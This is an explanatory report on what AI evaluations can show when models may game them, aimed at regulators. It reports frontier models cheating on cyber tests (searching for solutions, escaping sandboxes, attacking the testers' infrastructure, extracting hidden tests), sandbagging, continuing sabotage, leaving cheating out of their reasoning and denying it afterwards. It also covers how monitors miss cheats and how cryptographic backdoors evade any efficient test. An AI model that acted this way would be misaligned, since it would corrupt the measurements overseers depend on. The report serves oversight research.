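# What AI evaluations can and cannot show about a model that may be gaming them, and what this means for regulators

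## What AI evaluations measure and who relies on them

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Most of the models at issue are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce text and can operate software when connected to it. Developers test their models before release, and several governments have set up institutes to test the most capable ones, known as frontier models. The results inform decisions about release, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) calls evaluations the primary evidence for the industry's safety cases, the structured arguments developers make that a system is safe in a particular setting.

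### From a task to a score

Hacking tests are a good first example because their scoring is simple. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, hides a "flag" in a simulated computer system and asks a model to find it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that the flag is a sequence of letters and numbers. Finding it involves the kind of work an attacker does, such as exploiting a security flaw or reverse-engineering a compiled program.

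On its own, a language model only writes text. The testers therefore put it inside a scaffold, which AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes as a set of tools, a prompting procedure and some error handling. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the model reads that output and writes its next command. A model working in such a loop is called an agent. The loop continues until the model hands in the flag, stops trying or reaches the testers' limit on computing. One attempt from start to finish is called a run. Most current models also write out their reasoning as they work, which is called a chain of thought. The transcript is the full record of a run, including the model's reasoning, actions and outputs.

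Software then checks whether the model found the flag. A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the score is usually a success rate over several runs. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), each model normally attempted each task ten times. Grading is harder when there is no flag. For open-ended biology questions, a second language model marks the answer against a rubric that specialists wrote, and the testers calibrate that grader with scores from human experts. Either way, the score leaves out most of what the transcript contains. A captured flag counts as a success whether the model broke in through the intended weakness or found the answer on a website.

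Some evaluations involve people. In expert red teaming, specialists spend hours probing what a model will help with and how well its protections work. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools. In one such study by AISI, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. These methods resemble real use more closely, but they cost far more, and testers can apply them to only a few risks.

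### Capability and propensity

The flag task is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do when it is trying. In spring 2026, for instance, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulated cyberattacks from beginning to end. This result is evidence about GPT-5.5's skill, not about whether it would ever attack a system unasked.

Testers use a propensity evaluation to find out what a model tends to do when it has a choice. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes one with 297 scenarios, in which a model acts as a research agent inside an AI company and carries out a whole piece of safety research with no human stepping in. The scenarios vary in the purpose and method of the research, and in whether the work would threaten the model's own continued operation. Language-model graders searched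 the transcripts for sabotage, and humans reviewed their verdicts. They found no spontaneous sabotage by any of the four models tested, all from Anthropic. In a second version, the model took over a task in which earlier reasoning and actions already amounted to sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did.

In a capability evaluation, the tester pushes the model to perform as well as it can. Doing so in a propensity evaluation would spoil the result, because that evaluation is meant to show what the model does when left to itself.

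### Drawing out a model's best performance

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance with prompts, tools or further training. On a public set of software engineering tasks, AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with the strongest model using a minimal scaffold. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit on computing also changes both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve. A capability score therefore describes a model combined with a particular scaffold, computing limit and amount of human effort. In 2024 AISI conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get nearly as much from a model as a well-motivated outsider might. Elicitation can also overstate a model's capability if testers tune their methods on the same tasks they later score, so AISI keeps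 two separate sets of tasks.

Safety measures interfere with elicitation. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, separate filters that detect and block such requests or the answers to them. If a tester asks a protected model to break into a server and it declines, it scores zero, and the tester learns something about its safeguards but almost nothing about its hacking skill. An attacker may still be able to use that skill, since by the end of 2025 AISI had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which follows instructions without the usual refusals, and for the means to switch the filters off. They can then measure the model's ability before judging whether the safeguards are strong enough to contain it.

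AISI has gone further in its cyber tests. Some of them take place on simulated networks called cyber ranges, where the testers also gave agents access to the open internet because a capable human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* notes that this combination does not reflect how developers offer the models to the public. Such a result describes the most a model can do, which is more than an ordinary customer will get from it.

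### Who does the testing, and with what access

The evidence a tester can gather depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. With white-box access, they can also see its internal workings, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a prompt. In practice, access is often somewhere between the two. A tester may be able to read the model's chain of thought, or train it further through an interface, without having a copy of the model.

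The developers' own teams have the most access to a model. They can examine its internals and test it at any stage of training, and they know how they trained it. They publish their findings in a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks that the company issues when it releases the model. But they are judging their own product, and one reason AISI gives for outside testing is that it removes real or apparent conflicts of interest.

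AISI is the largest of the public testers discussed here. The British government set it up in 2023, and by December 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, some before release and some after. Developers work with it voluntarily. Its list of what good testing requires includes the helpful-only model, control over the safeguards, an interface for further training and regular technical discussions with the company's own evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have given AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but its access is still incomplete. When AISI studied how models reason while they cheat, it had to leave out OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it could not fully see their reasoning.

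The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed again in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page titled with the current name, says its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Most of its published work still uses the name CAISI. Its first agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently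 supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

CAISSI is small for this task. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story published by ABC News, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent head. Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had recently begun reporting informally to the White House, which worries critics who want its findings free of political influence. The center still seems to publish some research, although the story says it has stopped. NIST lists an August 2026 item on a Chinese model and a draft guide to uplift studies that is open for comment until February 2027. But Congress has asked why the center suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular systems.

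The last two organisations are private. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit best known for measuring AI progress by the length of the tasks models can finish, based on the time a human expert would need. AISI uses this method for its cyber results. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In one set of its tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being under evaluation in up to a third of the runs, a finding that Li and colleagues cite. METR and Apollo have no official powers. Their access depends on their agreement with each developer, and the terms vary by company and model.

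### How a score becomes a decision

A threshold links the score to a decision. Testers start with a risk model, which sets out the steps by which an AI system could contribute to a particular harm, and identify the ability those steps depend on. The capability threshold is the level of that ability at which somebody has to act. AISI wanted to attach a set of evaluations to each threshold and define in advance which results would lie above it. A developer can release a model that scores below the threshold with ordinary protections, but a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards, perhaps stricter filters, tighter security around the model or a delay. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluations of dangerous capabilities as a common trigger for such conditional plans, though the details vary with the law or company policy.

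AISI does not license models. It said in 2024 that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes AISI's findings as helping companies make their own release decisions.

Low scores can also limit further testing. In 2024, AISI planned to begin with automated tests that take a few days. It would move on to one or two weeks of manual work, and then to several weeks of expert study, only if the earlier results were concerning. An early underestimate could therefore end the testing before anyone looked closely. AISI listed this among its open questions.

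### Three ways a model can bend the result

Evaluation gaming covers three kinds of behaviour that can make a model's evaluation results inaccurate. These behaviours skew the results in different directions.

A model cheats on a test when it reaches the goal by an action that is out of scope or forbidden, which makes it look more capable than it is. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman's account of CAISI's own tests, reports that some models were asked to exploit a specific flaw in a server but instead crashed it with a flood of traffic. The automatic scorer counted this as a success. An inflated score may lead a developer to impose safeguards that the model does not yet need, or a customer to trust it with work it cannot do. Every model that AISI has checked for cheating has attempted it. Even when testers catch the cheating, they may be left without a usable result. AISI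 reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model that sandbags performs below its real ability on an evaluation. This hides the ability, so a dangerous model may be released with fewer safeguards than it needs. To study sandbagging, researchers build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known fault, and try out ways of detecting that fault. Taylor and colleagues used models that do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contains a password, which lets the researchers confirm that the ability is there.

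The third kind begins with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. The model may state this in its chain of thought, or the recognition may exist only in its internal workings. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity could tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance in all six models it examined. Recognition distorts a result only when it changes the model's behaviour, and the change has no fixed direction. Li and colleagues point out that in a propensity evaluation a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or behave badly because it treats the setting as a simulation without consequences. In a capability evaluation it may sandbag or cheat. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which the effects differed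 in both size and direction from model to model, so testers cannot apply a standard correction to the score.

Describing a model as "gaming" an evaluation does not imply that it consciously intends anything. AISI applies the word cheating "without necessarily implying deceptive intent", and Hamin and Edelman define it by the damage to the measurement, so a model can cheat because it misunderstands the rules. A model can also respond differently to prompts that look like tests merely because training gave it different habits for them. One cause of sandbagging that Taylor and colleagues consider is a developer's mistake, in which training meant to delete a dangerous ability only suppresses it, so the model fails the test but still has the ability.

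## Why success in a test proves an ability but failure does not prove its absence

Suppose a tester asks a model to break into a simulated server, and the model succeeds by exploiting the intended flaw. The tester now knows that the model can break into that server, and no later failure will change this. If the model fails, the tester learns only that it did not break in with this prompt, these tools and this much computing power. The model may lack the skill, but it might also have succeeded with a better scaffold, or it might have held back.

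Success in a test proves an ability only if the model did not cheat. In some formats a model can also succeed by guessing, and one that knows nothing about virology will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. Even a real success shows only that the model can do the task tested. A model that can break into an undefended simulated server may still fail against a company with a security team.

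### The score as a lower bound

A short formula makes the asymmetry exact. For a given model and task, let e stand for an elicitation method, meaning one particular combination of prompt, tools, computing limit and further training. Let S(e) be the model's true success rate under that method, E the set of all methods that anyone could use, and e₀ the method the testers chose. Then

S(e₀) ≤ max S(e), taken over every e in E.

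The left side is what the testers measure, apart from statistical error due to the limited number of runs. The right side is the best score that any method would elicit, which is roughly what people mean by the model's capability. Testers who try ten methods and report the best result still have only a lower bound, because a method they did not try might score higher. More effort can narrow the gap, but testers cannot tell from the scores how much of it remains. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) likewise argues that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance.

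Which methods belong in E depends on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart argue that if the worry is criminals misusing a model, testers need to consider only the abilities that people can draw out of it. A model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes is a harder case, because it might use abilities that no human tester found.

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, METR found that on certain agentic tasks, changing the elicitation method made much more difference than changing the model version. A failed test is therefore almost never enough to conclude that the model cannot do X.

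*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it "a commonplace" that tests give only a lower bound on capability. It offers a more general reason for this than weak elicitation, which is that evaluators can certify only the differences their tests can detect. If a model that lacks a skill and a model that is hiding it give the same answers to every question asked, the tester cannot tell which one they are testing. A further question might separate them, so matching answers so far do not show that the models are the same.

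### No bad act in 300 runs

Propensity evaluations run into the same problem when they find nothing, although here statistics can put a number on the finding. Suppose a model completes 300 test runs without sabotaging any of them, about the size of AISI's evaluation with 297 scenarios. If the model sabotages a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no sabotage at all is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The testers look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

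(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

A model that sabotaged 1% of its runs would complete all 300 runs without sabotage only about one time in twenty. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the bound after n clean runs is about 3/n when n is large.

A sabotage rate of 1% may still be far too high. A model that handled a million jobs a day and sabotaged just under 1% of them would spoil nearly 10,000 jobs daily. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs. The graders also have to notice the sabotage. If they miss half of it, the 1% bound doubles to 2%. And 300 small variations on a few scenarios are not fully independent, so they may provide much less evidence than 300 independent runs.

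All this arithmetic describes behaviour in the test. It carries over to deployment only if the test runs resemble the work the model does there, and a model that recognises tests breaks that assumption. Say a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise acts as it would in deployment. If it recognises a share r of the runs, only the remaining (1 − r)n runs bear on its behaviour in deployment, and the bound becomes

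p < 3 / ((1 − r)n), approximately.

If the model recognises a third of the 300 runs, the bound rises from 1% to 1.5%. If it recognises 90%, the testers have 30 useful runs and a bound of about 10%. If it recognises them all, the testers have no bound, and more runs of the same kind won't provide one. Testers seldom know what share of the runs the model recognises, since it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

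*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a theorem about the last case. When a model's behaviour depends on whether someone is evaluating it, a finite number of interactions cannot settle whether it has the aims its developers intended. In an artificial demonstration, the researchers gave Meta's Llama-3 a switch that reacts to explicit signs of an evaluation, and standard black-box audits could not distinguish the modified model from a well-behaved one. This shows that such a model can exist, but not that developers are producing them.

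### What a pass does to a regulator's estimate

A regulator has to decide how far a good result should change their mind. Suppose they give a 5% chance that a new model is dangerous and concealing it. To keep the sum simple, the other 95% is the chance that the model is harmless, and harmless models always pass. Let q be the chance that a concealing model passes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

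P(concealing, given a pass) = 0.05q / (0.05q + 0.95).

If concealing models always pass the test, as harmless ones do, q is 1 and the regulator's estimate stays at 5%. If the test catches a fifth of concealing models, q is 0.8 and the estimate falls to 0.04/0.99, or about 4%. For the estimate to fall below 1%, the test would have to catch roughly four out of five.

Ten versions of a test may be worth little more than one, because a model that hides an ability from one test will probably hide it from the next for the same reason. If the ten tests were instead independent, and each caught a fifth of concealing models, they would bring the figure down to about 0.6%.

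Testing is still useful against models that hide nothing. Suppose the regulator in the example also sees a 15% chance that the model is openly dangerous, and the test catches every openly dangerous model but no concealing ones. A pass then cuts the total chance of danger from 20% to about 6%. The remaining risk is all from concealment, which is slightly more likely than the original 5% because the pass has ruled out an openly dangerous model.

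The starting figures are invented, and regulators will disagree about the real ones. For any starting figure, the conclusion depends on how often concealing models pass compared with harmless ones. Nobody can estimate that from a pass alone, so researchers have to try the test on model organisms, as Taylor and colleagues did in their auditing games.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

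Better tests would lower q for many models, but some models would escape any feasible test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this under standard cryptographic assumptions. A backdoor is a concealed mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a particular trigger. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The model is accurate, but anyone with the company's secret key can change a few digits of an application, perhaps the last digits of the loan amount, and have it approved. Spot checks will not reveal this, because ordinary applications almost never contain the trigger.

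Their first theorem applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and to testers with black-box access. The construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. It works as follows:

1. The malicious trainer adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original model.
2. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature.
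3. If the signature is valid, the checker takes over and gives whatever output the trainer wants.
4. Otherwise the original model answers as it always did.

Without the key, a tester would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The theorem therefore rules out every efficient test, meaning one that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. White-box access would not help the tester find a triggering input either, but it might reveal that the network contains a signature checker, which this construction does not disguise.

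The second theorem removes even that clue, for a much narrower class of models. It covers networks with a single hidden layer whose first set of weights consists of random numbers that training never adjusts. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data but draws those random numbers from a doctored source, built around a secret direction s. To detect this, a tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. They receive many pairs (y, z), in which y is a random vector, and must decide whether z is a random number between 0 and 1 or follows the rule

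z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1).

Here ⟨y, s⟩ measures how far y extends along the secret direction, γ is a scaling factor, e is a little random noise, and "mod 1" means that only the fractional part is kept. Someone who knows the secret can flip the model's decision on any input by adding the backdoor key. Anyone else sees what looks like ordinary randomness, even with access to all the weights and training data.

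This guarantee depends on the difficulty of finding approximately shortest vectors in an arbitrary lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a similar construction for another kind of one-layer network, the ReLU network. That construction depends on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, a statistical problem.

The loan approval example also applies to dangerous abilities. A determined tester might find by chance the password that unlocks one of Taylor and colleagues' models. If the model required a signature instead, the tester could not find it that way.

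### Whether the assumptions still hold in late 2026

No one has proved any of these assumptions, and AI systems have recently made progress against cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems but ruled out any effect on the American post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

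The black-box theorem holds as long as any one-way function exists, so breaking some systems in current use does not refute it. Goldwasser (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026) judged a day earlier that, on the available evidence, the mathematical foundations of digital security are not crumbling. Goldwasser is well placed to judge, but also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Because the companies are keeping their methods secret, outsiders cannot yet check how extensive the weaknesses are.

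On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices. These lattices have extra algebraic regularity that makes encryption more efficient, and the new attack exploits it (Ryan, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026). The white-box backdoor relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have this regularity. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) relays Anthropic's report that the company found no better attack on mainstream unstructured systems, with or without a quantum computer. CIRG adds that other results in the collection strengthen the theory behind those systems.

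Two further results come closer to breaking the assumption but do not break it. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE* (Hu, 2026) presents an attack on unstructured versions of learning with errors, a close relative of the problem behind the backdoor. For a secret of length n, the running time is 2 raised to a multiple of n/ln ln n. This is less than exponential but grows faster than any fixed power of n, and the theorem excludes only tests that run in polynomial time. CIRG also mentions attacks that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Those attacks target structured lattices and are also only slightly faster than exponential.

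The black-box theorem and the lattice-based white-box theorem therefore still hold. These assessments do not cover sparse principal component analysis, so they give no reason for confidence in the ReLU version.

### Why ordinary training is a different case

The theorems are worst-case results. They show that a malicious trainer can build an undetectable backdoor, so no efficient test can certify every possible model. They give no reason to think that training a model in the usual way will produce such a backdoor. The first construction requires someone to generate a key and install a signature checker, and the second requires someone to tamper with the random numbers.

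The white-box result also concerns a much simpler kind of model than today's language models, which have many layers and adjust all of them during training. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call it a proof of concept, and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They do show that their signature-based backdoors can survive it, by proving that a trainer can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, leaves it unchanged.

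A more recent result suggests that learning from examples is a poor way for a model to acquire a cryptographic lock. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise a trigger, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could recover the trigger by running the same training procedure. So a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when it was a hard cryptographic problem.

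Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of the trigger, but an evaluator usually has none. The result concerns rebuilding a known trigger and does not help anyone notice that a backdoor exists. Testers could therefore miss a learnable trigger because they never tried it. For an honestly trained model this is the more realistic worry, and testers can reduce the risk by varying their prompts and making their tests look more like real work. The cryptographic theorems matter most when a regulator has reason to distrust the developer or someone with access to the training.

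### When a low score reveals knowledge

A failure can itself be evidence of ability if the score is well below chance. Someone who knows none of the answers on a two-option test will get about half of them right by guessing. If they get only 30 out of 100, ignorance is a poor explanation, because guessing produces a score that low only about once in 25,000 attempts. They must have known many of the answers and avoided them. Clinical psychologists use this reasoning to identify patients who fake memory problems. On two-option tests, the method rarely flags an honest patient, but it misses most fakers because they seldom score that low.

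In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the method on three small language models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so chance was 10%. Cacioli told the models to underperform deliberately and to answer as a much weaker model would. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

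Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction. Llama followed it, but unexpectedly favoured the middle of the list, answering E 32% of the time and F 26%, wherever the right answer was. Its accuracy actually rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions whose correct answer was E.

A different instruction did produce the effect. When Cacioli asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy in economics fell to 2.4%, from 54.6% normally. Phi scored below 10% in all four subjects, and Llama in none. Qwen and Phi could therefore steer away from right answers, but did not do so when told to "underperform". With ten options, though, a model can score below chance by picking an obviously wrong one, without knowing which is right.

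Since the options had kept their original order, Llama's preference might have reflected how the test's writers arranged them. Cacioli's follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), rotated the options and found that the preference remained. Llama chose E 51% of the time before the rotation and 50% after it. With the options rotated, its accuracy was 72% when the right answer was at E and 4% when it was at A. That 4% is well below chance even though Llama was not avoiding the right answer, so a tester who uses this method has to spread the correct answers evenly across positions.

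The evidence for a fixed habit is less clear on individual questions. Llama gave the same letter before and after the rotation on only 37% of questions, below the 50% Cacioli had set in advance as confirmation. Cacioli proposes treating a lopsided spread of answers as a sign of sandbagging, but only one small model showed the pattern, under a blunt instruction, and nobody knows how often ordinary prompts would produce it. A more capable model could avoid both a lopsided spread and a below-chance score. Van der Weij and colleagues, cited in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, found that developers can train a model to imitate a weaker model's scores, and a weaker model does not score below chance.

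## How models cheat on evaluations and inflate their scores

Capturing a flag proves a model's hacking skill only if the model did not cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported how often five leading models had tried to cheat on these tasks. Cheating has to be defined carefully here because the task itself is a break-in. The model is supposed to attack the target server, but attacking the computer that hosts the test counts as cheating. None of the prompts told the models to cheat.

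All five models tried it at least some of the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates and puts the sample at 475 runs per model. Multiplying each rate by 475 gives the number of runs:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating | Out of 475 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 54 |
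| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 37 |

That is 261 of 2,375 runs, or about one in nine. The exact order of the models means little because, with 475 runs per model, chance alone can move a rate by two or three percentage points either way. The seven-run difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol may well be noise. The 30-run difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is too large for chance to explain if the runs are independent. But repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent, and one task with an obvious loophole could account for many of the cases.

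Because there were so many transcripts, AISI used another language model as a monitor to read the reasoning and actions in each run and label both the run and its individual steps. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cheating that people had already identified to estimate how many cases it misses. Because the monitor may miss some cases, AISI presents the rates as lower bounds, but this holds only if the remaining false alarms are fewer than the missed cases. The rates also include attempts that achieved nothing, so they do not show how much cheating raised any score.

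### From web searches to an attack on the testers

Some models searched the internet for published solutions. Others probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer, or attacked machines that were not the target, including the one they were running on. Some runs combined several of these methods. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the OpenAI models mostly attacked other systems and searched the web. The Claude models more often got around the restrictions of the sandbox, the closed-off environment where a test runs.

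In the most extreme case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that it had no solution. The model kept trying, and set off a security alert when it wrote code and ran it on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt caused no damage or leak, but AISI concedes that it could have succeeded against less secure systems. AISI has since tightened its security. In August 2026, it reported a separate incident in which agents acted against real people during a cyber test. After that incident, it also added real-time monitoring of its evaluations, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

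NIST's *Background* to its own work on cheating describes how researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, so that any pass had to be a cheat. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

AISI found no such trend. Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, and GPT-5.4 had a higher rate than its two successors. AISI concludes that how a developer trains a model strongly influences cheating, and that capability alone does not explain it. Five models from two companies are too few to rule out a modest link between capability and cheating. Attempts and successes may also follow different trends, since a more capable model could try to cheat no more often than its predecessor but succeed more often when it tries.

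### Asking the model, or reading its reasoning

Asking a model whether it cheated is simple but unreliable. When AISI asked, models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often a model acknowledged the action but presented it as allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes reflect a genuine misunderstanding. An admission is still useful because it shows testers a step to check, but a denial is weak evidence that a model did not cheat if models that cheated also deny it.

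The chain of thought often didn't reveal the cheating, though it seems more promising than asking the model about its conduct, because the model writes it while it works. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 left no reasoning trace in 87% of its cheating cases. That model uses adaptive reasoning, so it writes out its reasoning for only some actions. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of cases.

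Models sometimes broke the rules even when their reasoning addressed them. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning raised the question of whether using the control interface of the test's computers would be a violation, and the model then took a different prohibited action. A monitor could catch a run like this from the reasoning alone, but to catch Opus 4.7's unexplained steps it would also have to examine the commands, as AISI's monitor does. Monitoring may also get harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

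### What AISI's assurance covers

AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in the results it reports. By "successfully" it means without getting caught. AISI cannot know about cheating it didn't catch, so it could honestly say this even if some had occurred.

The assurance means that people looked for cheating and kept what they found from inflating the scores. Whether it shows more than that depends on how likely the reviewers were to notice a cheat. They should have a fairly good chance on flag tasks, because the transcript records the model's commands and a reviewer who knows the intended solution can check whether the model got the flag by exploiting the intended flaw. A cheat would have to look like a legitimate break-in to pass that check. Open-ended work, such as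 research, may have no known solution to compare with.

Testing the monitor on known examples also can't show how often it misses kinds of cheating that people don't recognise. If it catches 95 out of 100 cheats that people had already identified, its miss rate is about 5% only for the kinds they can recognise. AISI expects that manual review and monitors may become less effective as models improve.

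### How cheating changes a score

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of hacking tasks. It solves 30 legitimately, captures the flag by cheating in 10, and fails the other 60. If nobody reads the transcripts, its score is 40%. If the testers find the 10 attempts that involved cheating, they can score them in three ways, each of which assumes something about what the model would have done without cheating.

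If a model passes 40 of 100 runs but cheats on 10 of those 40, its score depends on how the evaluator treats the cheated runs. Counting them as failures gives 30% and assumes that the model could not have solved any of them. Counting them as successes gives 40% and assumes that it could have solved them all. Discarding them gives 30 out of 90, or 33%, and assumes that the model would have done as well on these runs as on the rest, which is doubtful if models tend to cheat on the tasks they find hardest. A developer whose policy requires stronger safeguards at 35% would need them only if the cheated runs counted as successes.

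Counting cheats as failures keeps the score a lower bound on the model's ability. But cheating can then hide an ability, because a model that takes a shortcut on a task it could have solved gets no credit. This lowers the score just as sandbagging would, even if the model was trying to score as high as possible.

### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of treatment can matter far more in a real evaluation. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release (METR, 2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and may not be able to work unaided for two hours.

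METR gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. In a common form, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time t, β sets how steeply this chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance is one half.

METR treats a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model METR had evaluated with its ReAct harness, one of its standard scaffolds. On one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade it. On another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The three treatments gave very different horizons:

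| Treatment of cheated runs | Invented example | METR's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 33% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 40% | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, partly because there are few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, only 31 would take a human eight hours or more, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the results include no length at which it usually fails, and the fitted value of h is far longer than any task METR tested. Counting a few of those passes as failures brings h back down. Discarding those passes instead left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so its interval extends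 to more than a year of round-the-clock work.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 a result of 11.3 hours. That puts it roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. Because its independent measurement had failed, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR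 says the review did not change its conclusions and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

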